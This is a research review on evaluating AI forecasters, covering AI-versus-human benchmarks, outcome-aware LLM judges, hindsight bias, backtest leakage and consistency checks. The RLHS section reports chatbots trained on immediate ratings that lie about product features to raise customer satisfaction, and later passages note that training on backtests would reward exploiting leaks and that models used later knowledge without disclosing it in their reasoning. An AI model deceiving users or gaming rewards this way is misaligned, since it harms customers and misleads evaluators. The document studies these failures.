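The human sample behind this comparison is small. Dominus reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024. By August 2026, the results covered 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions, which ForecastBench generates from series such as share prices or counts of protests. The 521 are far from independent, because the original 200 questions included 90 market questions, which leaves only 110 dataset questions, each asked for several resolution dates. Market and dataset questions have equal weight in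 the overall score, so the 57 market outcomes determine half of it.

For the market questions, Dominus gives intervals relative to the market price on the day the forecasts were due. A negative figure means a better Brier score than the market's:

| Forecaster | Difference from the market | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |

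Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is 0.0047. They answered different questions, so their errors are probably close to independent. Assuming independence, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.029 in Cassi's favor to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favor. Both ends of that interval are larger than the superforecasters' advantage over the market.

Testing many forecasters creates another problem, because some will look good by luck. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters beat the price. Dominus considers it fair to test these two on their own because others had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters but less so for Cassi, which drew attention by topping the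 same leaderboard.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has raised two objections to the parity claim. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. *Not So Fast* adds that models may be copying market prices. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

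The superforecasters saw market prices too, so copying those prices doesn't give AI an unfair advantage. But it makes equal scores less informative, because forecasters who start from the same price will get similar scores even if one of them has much more to add. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 on the index with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%.

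### No significant difference is not the same as equality

Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Cup in August, including first. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but nevertheless considers such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

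Cup rankings also depend on which entrants are counted. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group.

The evidence fits Alexander's claim, but it also fits a small human lead. *FutureEval Spring Results* warns that its result "should not be confused with a tie". A test with few questions will usually find no significant difference, even between forecasters of unequal skill. To show that two forecasters are practically equal, researchers have to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then collect enough outcomes to rule out a gap of that size. At the usual 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap has to lie within the chosen limits.

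If five points on the Metaculus scale is the smallest gap that matters, the bots pass for spring 2026, where the 90% interval runs from −4.3 to 1.8, and narrowly fail for summer, where it runs from about −5.6 to 5.0. Five points is the difference between giving the actual outcome 50% and giving it 47.6%. The summer result is weaker evidence of equality, even though the gap was smaller and the p-value much higher, because the margin of error was wider. With a limit of two points, the bots would fail in both seasons.

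The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026 to replace the two-year-old human baseline. A strict test of whether AI and human forecasters are equal would still need many more questions than people usually answer. If the two were exactly equal and scores varied as they did on Metaculus in spring, the test would need about 700 independent questions, seven times as many as the professionals answered, to have an 80% chance of showing that they were within two points of each other.

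## Does it help to show the judge the outcome?

Telling a judge what happened helps most when the outcome settles a factual claim, such as whether a product had the feature a customer asked for. It helps less when the judge is assessing how well a forecaster reasoned, because outcomes also depend on luck, and knowing the outcome can distort the judge's view of the reasoning.

Scoring formulas can't grade an argument, a suggestion to sell or a warning about a particular risk. A judge who reads only the text can grade these, but may reward length more than accuracy. A judge who also knows what happened might do better.

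### How Hindsight Preference Optimization works

Cui and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, Hindsight Preference Optimization, which needs no human ratings. They used it to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a model nearly 60 times smaller than the "teacher" from the same family that wrote its first examples. The training had four steps:

1. The teacher wrote several pieces of advice for each of 1,395 share charts from 2013 to 2016.
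2. An LLM judge, Pixtral Large, saw each chart with the next five trading days added and ranked the advice. The small model learned to imitate the top-ranked advice.
3. The small model wrote several pieces of advice of its own for each chart, and the judge ranked them in the same way.
4. The best and worst pieces for each chart became a preference pair, and the small model trained on these pairs.

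The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of training on pairs. For a chart x, better advice y⁺ and worse advice y⁻, training reduces this quantity:

Loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) ÷ π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) ÷ π₀(y⁻|x))]) − α × log π(y⁺|x)

- π(y|x) is the probability that the model would write the text y when shown chart x.
- π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a reference copy of the model that doesn't change during training.
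- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities, and α is the weight of the last term.

Training lowers the loss by making the better advice more likely than it is under the reference copy, and the worse advice less likely. At the start, both copies give the same probabilities, so the square bracket is 0 and the first term is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better advice and halves that of the worse, the bracket rises to 1.39 and, with β at 0.1, the first term falls to 0.63. The first term could also fall if both pieces of advice became less likely, as long as the probability of the worse one fell by a larger factor. The last term discourages this by lowering the loss when the better advice is likely.

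The outcome affects training only through the judge's decision about which advice was better, because it doesn't appear in the formula. A pair counts the same whether the worse advice was slightly off or disastrous. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that rankings alone are a weak signal and that training was slow and unstable.

### How much of the improvement came from a rising market?

The trained model predicted the price direction correctly in 57.9% of the 235 test cases with a clear move, compared with 51.9% for its teacher. But 160 of the 235 moves were rises, so a model that always answered "up" would have scored 68.1%.

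Cui and colleagues also report how often each model was right about rises and about falls. From these figures one can calculate how often it predicted a rise, and what it would have scored by predicting rises at random equally often:

| Model | Correct direction | Predicted a rise | Score of random predictions at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (Qwen3-VL-235B) | 51.9% | 62% | 54.2% |
| Small model after imitation only | 53.3% | 65% | 55.6% |
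| Small model after DPO | 57.9% | 72% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56.1% | 73% | 58.4% |
| Always "up" | 68.1% | 100% | 68.1% |

The trained model did no better than random predictions with the same share of rises. About four points of its six-point lead over the teacher come from predicting rises more often. The other two come from the teacher doing slightly worse than chance, which could easily be bad luck.

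The model may have learned this optimism from the judge. Cui and colleagues describe the whole period from 2013 to 2017 as mostly rising. In such a period, a judge who knows the outcomes will tend to rank optimistic advice first, regardless of the reasoning behind it. The model can then lower its loss by becoming more optimistic, without getting better at reading charts. Nobody has tested the model in a falling market.

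Cui and colleagues found the lead over the teacher statistically significant, but their test treats the 235 cases as independent. The five shares are all in large technology companies (Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Alphabet and Microsoft), and their prices often move together. The test periods must also overlap, because each share has 73 five-day periods and a year of about 250 trading days has room for only 50 separate ones. If the cases came in groups of three with a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 118 independent cases, and the overlap would reduce that number further.

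Another LLM judge, Claude Opus 4, compared the models' advice after seeing the outcomes. It preferred the trained model's advice to the teacher's 56.8% of the time and to Claude Sonnet 3.7's 52.6% of the time. Part of this preference probably arose because the trained model forecast the right direction more often. If the judge had always chosen the advice with the right direction, and chosen at random when both or neither had it right, the trained model's six-point lead in direction would have given it a 53% win rate against the teacher. The remaining four points could come from better reasoning and risk estimates, or from wording that LLM judges favor. Using different judges for training and testing protects against the quirks of one judge but not against preferences they share, and no human expert checked the results.

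The experiment also lacks a control in which the judge ranks the advice without seeing the outcome, so ordinary preference training might have produced some of the same gains. Another control would be to show the judge the five days that followed a different chart. If the model's win rate still improved, knowledge of the real outcomes could not be the reason.

Cui and colleagues say they aimed to improve the reasoning and risk awareness of the advice, not to beat the market. This makes the poor record of predicting direction less damaging, but the method depends even more on whether the judge can recognize good analysis.

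### Can the outcome separate sound analysis from luck?

Cui and colleagues argue that a judge who knows the outcome can tell "sound analysis from lucky guesses", partly by checking whether the forces named in the advice drove the price. However, their judge saw only five more days of prices and volume. They acknowledge that news, company earnings and the wider economy also move share prices, and none of these appear in the charts. If a price falls after trading volume has been shrinking, the chart could look the same whether buyers lost interest or the company reported bad earnings.

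The longer chart shows the price's direction, path and volatility, as well as the largest loss. But a program can compare all of these with the advice, so they don't require a judge. The judge is needed to evaluate the reasoning, and the chart provides the least evidence about that.

Suppose a sound analyst gets the direction right 60% of the time and a guesser gets it right 50% of the time. When they disagree, the analyst is right in 60% of cases. A judge who prefers whoever got the direction right will therefore rank the guesser first in the other 40% of disagreements.

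Over many cases, these errors partly cancel out. But averaging can't remove a consistent bias in the judge, and psychologists have documented two that appear when people know the outcome.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias in people

Hindsight bias, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975, is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. *Postdiction*, a review of how later events change earlier impressions, gives the example of President Nixon's visit to China, after which people overestimated how well they had predicted the restoration of US-China relations. The effect is hard to correct. According to *Complexity in simulation-based education*, a psychology review found over 800 articles on it, and researchers have studied it in medicine, law and financial forecasting.

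Outcome bias affects how people rate a decision, even if their estimate of the odds doesn't change. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), researchers test for it by keeping the probabilities the same, and sometimes stating them outright, so that only the outcome can explain a change in the ratings.

In a well-known 1988 study by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, participants considered the case of a 55-year-old man who had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but some patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Participants rated this decision from −3 (very bad) to 3 (excellent).

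*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, repeated the test with different risks in the two versions. The operation had an 8% risk of death in the version where it succeeded and a 2% risk in the version where the patient died, so the decision to operate was better in the second version. Participants nevertheless gave the successful decision an average rating of 1.66 and the fatal one 0.88. When the survey repeated the question in a later round, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

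The two biases would affect a judge of forecasts differently. Suppose an analyst gave a company a 30% chance of bankruptcy and it went bankrupt. A judge with hindsight bias would think the evidence had supported a figure closer to 60%. A judge with outcome bias might agree that 30% was reasonable but still give the analyst's reasoning a lower grade.

Lowering the grade is sometimes justified. In the bypass example, participants know the risk, so the patient's death reveals nothing more about the decision. But nobody knows the true probability of a bankruptcy, so when one happens, it is some evidence that the analyst missed something. Because one outcome is weak evidence, the grade should change only a little.

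### Do language models have the same biases?

Recent models can resist hindsight bias, at least in simple cases. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models how likely outcomes were in 90 everyday situations. In separate sessions, Jhang told the models that an outcome had occurred and asked them to set that aside and say what they would have predicted. Hindsight bias would make the second estimate higher than the first, but it was slightly lower on average for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

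The result depended on how Jhang asked. Claude Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 percentage points higher when Jhang didn't tell it to set the outcome aside. Gemini, at its higher setting, shifted about four points further upward when it had to give five weighted estimates instead of one. The situations were short, and they were publicly available, so the models may have seen them during training. A model that can reconstruct a probability might still grade an argument unfairly.

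*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested something closer to outcome bias. An AI agent had to choose between two tools for a routine task, such as sending invoices. A log of at least 180 runs of each tool showed that one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. The agent chose the better tool, which then failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run. A new session of the same model then read the lesson and the full log before choosing a tool for the next run.

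Across 11 current models, fresh sessions that read the lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time on average, compared with 0.4% for those that read an irrelevant note. The effect was much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent, so some models may have taken the failure as a sign that the tool had broken. In the opposite case, where the worse tool succeeded by luck, the lesson had almost no effect.

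The average combines very different results from individual models. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after the chance failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. One of Claude Opus's lessons described a single failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

Nakayashiki also tested two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. A note telling the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced the average from 11.6% to 7.5%. It eliminated the problem for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Mistral Large 4 did slightly worse with it. Using the same instruction after both successes and failures, with the option of saying that nothing needed to change, reduced the average to 3.1%. A judge who has to rank two pieces of advice has no similar option, so allowing ties might help when both are equally sound, although Nakayashiki didn't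 test this.

Knowing the outcome had a stronger effect on older models. Nakayashiki cites a 2024 replication of a study on legal responsibility, in which knowing the outcome influenced language models much more than people. When GPT-4 was given a harmless and a harmful ending to the same story together, its probability estimates no longer differed, but it still assigned more blame after the harmful ending.

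LLM judges may also pay too little attention to reasoning. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among their known biases, meaning they miss logical errors and check only whether the final result is correct. Telling such a judge the outcome gives it a result to check and could make the problem worse.

None of these experiments had an LLM judge grade the same forecasting rationale with and without the outcome. They show that the risk exists for some models, but not how large it is in practice.

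### Feedback after simulated consequences

Knowing the outcome helps the judge more when the outcome depends little on luck. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots to advise customers in an invented shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the features of the three products on offer, but the customer had to ask about them.

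Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. If customers rate the chatbot before the product arrives, their ratings depend on what they expect, and the chatbot can raise their expectations by lying. Liang and colleagues describe the difference with two values:

Foresight value = expected benefit under the customer's beliefs after the conversation

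Hindsight value = expected benefit under a separate model's beliefs about the facts

On their scale, buying a suitable product at the lowest price is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution, but the chatbot claims that the cheapest one does and leaves the customer 90% sure of it. The purchase has a foresight value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but its real value is −1. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a value of 0. The lie therefore gets a higher rating than the honest answer if ratings are collected immediately, but a lower one if they are collected after delivery.

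Liang and colleagues used a language model to play the customer. It chose a product, learned from a simulation whether the product met the requirement, and only then compared the service of two chatbots. The researchers trained one version of a model on such comparisons and another on immediate ones. Then 200 people tried the two versions:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
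|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied at first, so immediate ratings would not have shown the difference. Those who had used the version trained on immediate feedback became much less satisfied once they knew whether their purchases met the requirements.

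Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the AI's own model generates the outcomes. The simulator doesn't base them on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer. This removes an incentive to lie, but it doesn't make the simulation accurate. In the shop, a table of features lists whether a television has 8K resolution. Next week's share price can't be looked up in a table, so the simulator can only forecast it.

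Suppose the true probability of a fall is 40%, but the simulator produces falls in 60% of its runs. A model scored against those runs gets the best expected Brier score by forecasting 60%, and more runs won't correct the error. Simulated outcomes can therefore be used to check whether advice is honest about known facts and what follows from them, but not whether a forecast is right about the real world.

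### Grading against reference reasoning

Ahamed and colleagues give the judge an example of good reasoning to compare with the model's own. In *TFRBench*, they produce this reference reasoning as follows:

1. A search program looks for real events that affected the series, including events during the period to be forecast.
2. A language model writes several explanations of how the series will develop.
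3. A separate forecasting program turns each explanation into numbers without seeing the true values.
4. A verifier picks the best explanation and keeps it if its forecast beats a repeat of the last seasonal cycle and the numbers match the reasoning. Otherwise, it explains what went wrong and the process repeats, for up to three rounds.

Gemini 3 Pro then compares the tested model's reasoning with the reference. It gives scores from 1 to 5 for relevance to the subject, correctness of the forecast, relevance of the events mentioned, and consistency between the reasoning and the numbers. Its scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.70.

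The method has a clear advantage over asking a judge whether an explanation sounds right, because it excludes fluent reasoning that leads to inaccurate forecasts. An explanation can become a reference only if another program can use it to make a reasonably accurate forecast.

But the reference reasoning draws on event information that the tested model could not have had. Ahamed and colleagues argue that the effects of events such as earnings reports and holidays would count as noise if the reference left those events out. Including them is sensible for explaining what happened, but it can be unfair as a standard for forecasts. A forecaster can know the date of an earnings report but not that the results will be bad, and the judge may still mark the forecaster down for not mentioning the bad results.

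Some explanations will also be accepted as references by luck. If an explanation has a 50% chance of beating the simple forecast by luck, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed 87.5% of the time. For Apple's share price, 509 of 809 cases produced an acceptable reference, each tested on only seven days of prices. Reasoning also helped least with share prices. Making a model reason before forecasting Amazon's share price raised its error from 0.715 to 1.114, where 1 is the simple forecast's typical error on past data. Ahamed and colleagues attribute this to "narrative bias", in which models invent causes for random movements.

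### Combining blind and informed judges

A judge who grades a whole forecast at once can let the outcome affect everything. It is safer to divide the forecast into parts and reveal the outcome only where it is needed. Suppose an analyst gives an airline a 70% chance of missing its profit target because fuel costs are rising, and warns that the shares could lose 10%:

| Part of the forecast | How to grade it | Does the grader know the outcome? |
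|---|---|---|
| A 70% chance of missing the target | Brier score | Yes |
| A possible loss of 10% | Formula that compares the estimate with the largest loss | Yes |
| The argument that rising fuel costs would hurt profits | Judge with the evidence available at the time | No |
| The claim that fuel costs caused the miss | Judge with the airline's later accounts | Yes |

For the blind grade, withholding the outcome is better than telling the judge to ignore it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, showed this for race and gender. They asked models to make decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the applicant's race and gender. Including these details shifted GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale. Telling it to ignore them increased the shift to 4.64,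 and asking what it would have decided without knowing them increased it to 9.24. A fresh session without these details could not be influenced by them. Jhang's newer models followed a similar instruction much better, but withholding the outcome works however well the model follows instructions.

In a backtest, leakage can affect the judge as well as the forecaster, so researchers need a judge whose training ended before the event or a text without names and dates. The blind grades should also be final before the judge sees the outcome.

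The questions about causes also need to be chosen in advance, such as whether the airline's fuel bill rose and whether it rose by more than the profit shortfall. If the fuel bill fell, the analyst's explanation was wrong even though the airline missed its target. If it rose by more than the shortfall, the explanation is plausible but not proved, because ticket sales may also have fallen. Specific questions make a judge less likely to be swayed by a general impression that the analyst was right.

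Researchers can also measure a judge's bias by showing it the same argument with the real outcome, with the opposite outcome and with no outcome. The grade for the reasoning should barely change. If it changes a lot, the judge is mostly grading the result.

Averaging over many cases reduces the effect of luck, but the cases have to cover different conditions. A judge or a model that sees a thousand charts from a rising market can still learn to treat optimism as good analysis. Evaluators can also use outcomes only in aggregate, as Karvetski and colleagues did to set the weights of their reasoning patterns. A surprising result then can't change how the judge reads the argument for that prediction.

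## What can be measured before the outcome arrives?

Nobody can grade a forecast about 2035 against its outcome until 2035. Researchers avoid the wait by testing models on past events whose outcomes they already know, or by grading new forecasts against a substitute for the outcome, such as a market price. Ratings of a forecast's written reasoning are another substitute, but they are a poor way to choose between reasonable forecasts.

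### How a backtest works

In a backtest, the model forecasts from a chosen date in the past. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* used 1 July 2026. It gave models 287 questions that were still open that day, let them read only what was public by then, and scored their forecasts against what had happened since. One question was whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter, published on 13 August, would exceed the previous quarter's first estimate of 0.6%.

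The score means the same as a live score only if no information from after the chosen date reaches the model and the test period resembles the one in which people will use the model. Later information can get in through the choice of questions, search results and the model's training.

### Questions that give away their answers

A backtest run in 2025 could include a question that was reasonable in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. The question resolved no when she died in 2022, but it could not have resolved yes until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A model can therefore rule out a yes from the date of the backtest, without any information about her health.

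Paleka and colleagues, who give this example, found the same flaw in published datasets. One contained questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset and at least 10% in another had this flaw. If a model spotted all of that 10% and had a Brier score of 0.20 on the other questions, its overall average would fall to 0.18. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping only questions that could have resolved to any of their possible answers before the test.

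Questions that researchers write afterward from news reports have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have asked this beforehand, so the fact that it was asked suggests the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions of this kind and gave it no news. It got over 80% of one dataset's yes-or-no questions right, when guessing would get 50%. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the same approach got only 55% and 59% right.

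The rule for selecting questions can also reveal which evidence to trust. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Polymarket questions using old posts from the discussion site Reddit. It kept only questions on which the posts strongly supported the side that later won. This ensured that the models had something useful to read, but it removed the cases in which the posts strongly supported the losing side. A model could do well on such a test by following the majority of posts but do much worse in real use.

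### Searches that return the future

Many backtests use an ordinary search engine with a date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked how well such filters work. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they collected about 100 pages from Google, with the filter set to the day the question opened. An LLM judge found major later information on at least one page for 71% of the questions, and a direct statement of the answer for 41%. With DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%. The leaks had several causes:

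- Pages change. A missile database from 2017 passed a 2021 date filter, although it listed launches up to 2023.
- Old articles carry new headlines. A 2016 article appeared next to a link about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
- Dates can be wrong. A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- Silence can be informative. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a model could infer that none had broken out by 2024.

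To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues took 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. The model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with leak-free pages and 0.108 with the worst leaks. This improvement is close to the worst case, because the researchers chose questions with direct leaks and gave the model only the leaking pages. But if leaks helped this much on 41% of questions and not at all on the rest, the average score would still improve by about 0.055, more than the 0.035 difference between GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout in Prophet Arena.

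Removing pages with later information doesn't solve the whole problem, because search engines also use later knowledge to rank old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, though few people outside the field had heard of it before the pandemic. Even if every page is old, the selection gives the model information about what later became important.

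More recent search services have the same weakness. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) used Exa, a search service popular with AI developers, and had to delete articles from after the cutoff. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) ran a stricter test. Starting in September 2026, it sent queries about 150 open questions to four search services every two days and saved the results. When it repeated the queries with date filters on after the questions had resolved, the results practically stated the outcome for up to 92% of the questions.

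### Frozen archives

The saved search results in *ForecastGym* can't contain later information, because the search services returned them while the questions were still open. They also preserve the original ranking. But someone has to start collecting them before the events happen.

A news archive can be used to test forecasts on any question within its dates. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) used 7.36 million dated articles to replay the first three months of 2026 one day at a time. They had found problems with the date filters of search services, so they blocked the models' access to the web. The models could revise their forecasts as articles arrived. GPT-5.5 did best, answering 25% of 330 open-ended questions correctly.

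*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* combines an archive of about 20 million news pages with live web search. An LLM reviewer reads each web page and withholds it if it contains later information or its timing is unclear. The reviewer rejected 16% of about 300,000 pages. When the researchers had it recheck 3,087 pages with more effort, it found 14 it should have withheld. If that sample was typical, about three pages with later information got through for every five forecasts, although most may have had nothing to do with the question.

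These leaks seem to have made little difference, since the archive can't leak and on its own gave models about four-fifths of the improvement they got from using both sources. The choice of questions was less protected from hindsight, because the researchers acknowledge that some were written with the outcomes visible.

The reviewer isn't shown the question or its answer, which prevents it from removing predictions because they are correct. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) also uses an LLM to filter the live web, but its filter is given the answer. In one case it withheld a forecast of award nominations that was published two days before the announcement, apparently because the forecast was right. Removing correct predictions while keeping wrong ones makes the evidence worse than what was available at the time.

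Even a leak-free archive affects the score, because it determines what the model can find out. In *ForecastGym*, changing the search service moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. In *Hindcast*, access to Reddit improved the scores of eight of nine models but often misled them about music charts. Most of the chart questions were about whether a song would reach number one, and the answer was usually no. Models tended to predict this correctly without Reddit, but with access to it they took fans' excitement as evidence for a yes.

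### Can a model forget what it knows?

An archive cannot remove what a model learned in training, so researchers prefer events from after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end according to the developer. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model may still know about events after this date. A version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and normally answered that it had no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly described a meeting in San Francisco on 15 November. It may have guessed, because in October the press had discussed a possible visit.

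The release date is a safer cutoff than the stated one, because a model can't have learned about later events unless the developer updates it. But using it leaves few questions, and only short-term ones, before the next model comes out. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* used stated cutoffs because most of its models came out after 1 July. As a check, it tested them without search. The best had a Brier score of about 0.20, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%, so none seemed to have learned many of the outcomes in training. In a related check, Chi and colleagues plotted accuracy without search against the date of the question. A drop after the cutoff suggests that the model had memorized some of the earlier outcomes.

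Telling a model to ignore what it knows is much easier but only partly works. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 201 questions that had resolved before all their knowledge cutoffs and 276 that had resolved after them. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction closed only 48% of the performance gap between the two sets. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics, where the press covers outcomes heavily.

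Differences in difficulty can't explain this, because early forecasts by people on Metaculus had similar Brier scores on the older questions (0.232) and the newer ones (0.243). Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204. On questions from after both models' training data ended, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

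Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. Even when given the instruction and asked to reason step by step, models trained for reasoning did 0.097 better on the older questions, compared with 0.067 for the other models. Yet 98.8% of their explanations did not mention later events. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. An earlier study, *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), also found that such instructions have both potential and limits. Masking details of the event only partly controls leakage, as Wen and Gui concluded in *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks* after masking 24 past events.

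Training a model on backtests would reward it for exploiting all these leaks. It could improve its score by opening pages that people keep updating, or by learning which kinds of question end up in such tests. One training question can also reveal the answer to another, since a model that has learned who won an election can infer who won the primary. Paleka and colleagues point out that sorting the questions by date prevents this, but then the model only practises predicting a short time ahead.

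### Consistency checks

A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance and its negation a 60% chance has made a mistake, whatever happens. Suppose the forecaster bets on these beliefs by paying 60 cents for each of two contracts, one that pays a dollar if the event happens and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. The forecaster spends $1.20 and gets back exactly $1. The seller makes a guaranteed profit of 20 cents, known as arbitrage.

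Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use such profits to measure inconsistency. In their version, the forecaster's probabilities are the opening prices of a market in which every trade moves the price. A trader who moves a statement's probability from 60% to 50% receives:

- ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) = −0.18 if the statement is true
- ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) = +0.22 if it is false

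Exactly one of the two statements is true. By moving both to 50%, the trader therefore makes 0.04 whatever happens. In general, if the forecaster gives the event a probability a and its negation a probability b, the largest guaranteed profit is:

Profit = −2 × ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The profit is zero when a and b add up to 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.01, the threshold at which Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues start to count a check as failed. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they give a profit of 0.057 because the same error matters more near certainty.

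They used ten kinds of check. One tests whether the forecast stays the same when the question is reworded. Another tests whether conditional probabilities are consistent. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of an interest rate cut and a 40% chance that shares will rise if there is one, it has to give a 20% chance of both happening.

Grading forecasts this way assumes that the weaknesses that make a model inconsistent also make it inaccurate. To test this, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues compared the guaranteed profits with Brier scores for about a dozen combinations of models and prompts from 2024. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. For comparison, they used the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

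| Correlation with Brier score | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The checks together did only slightly better than an exam unrelated to forecasting. A second measure of inconsistency, based on a statistical test, did better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66 for all ten checks. With 12 independent forecasters, unrelated quantities would have a correlation stronger than 0.58, positive or negative, about 5% of the time. Several of the forecasters were the same model with a different prompt, so even that 5% understates the role of chance. The 0.92 is also the best result from many checks, which makes it look better than it would on new data.

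A perfectly consistent forecaster can still be wrong. For example, someone who is certain that the losing candidate will win an election can make hundreds of forecasts that agree with each other. A forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation and rewording checks but fails the conditional check, because if A has a 50% chance and B has a 50% chance given A, the chance of both is 25%.

Consistency is a risky training target. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove certain kinds of contradiction. The forecasts became more consistent on checks for those contradictions, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved. Consistency checks are most useful for finding errors in forecasts that nobody can grade for years. The same researchers published 3,000 such checks for questions that resolve by 2028, which will show whether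 the more consistent models were also more accurate.

### Market prices and expert crowds

Where a prediction market exists, its price can serve as a temporary standard:

Interim score = (forecast − market price)²

The median forecast of a group of experts can replace the price. Either way, the standard is assumed to be close to the best probability anyone could give on the available evidence.

For most models so far, this has been a reasonable assumption. On the *ForecastGym* questions, which excluded near-certain events, opening market prices had a Brier score of 0.215, and every model tested did worse. In the cases where models were furthest behind the market, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models had missed as to information they had misread.

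But the market price stops working as a standard as forecasters become as accurate as the market. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, the three best models with search scored slightly above the market, although on only 54 questions. Suppose the market price is 40% and the true probability is 60%. A model that correctly forecasts 60% gets an interim penalty of 0.04, while one that copies the price gets none.

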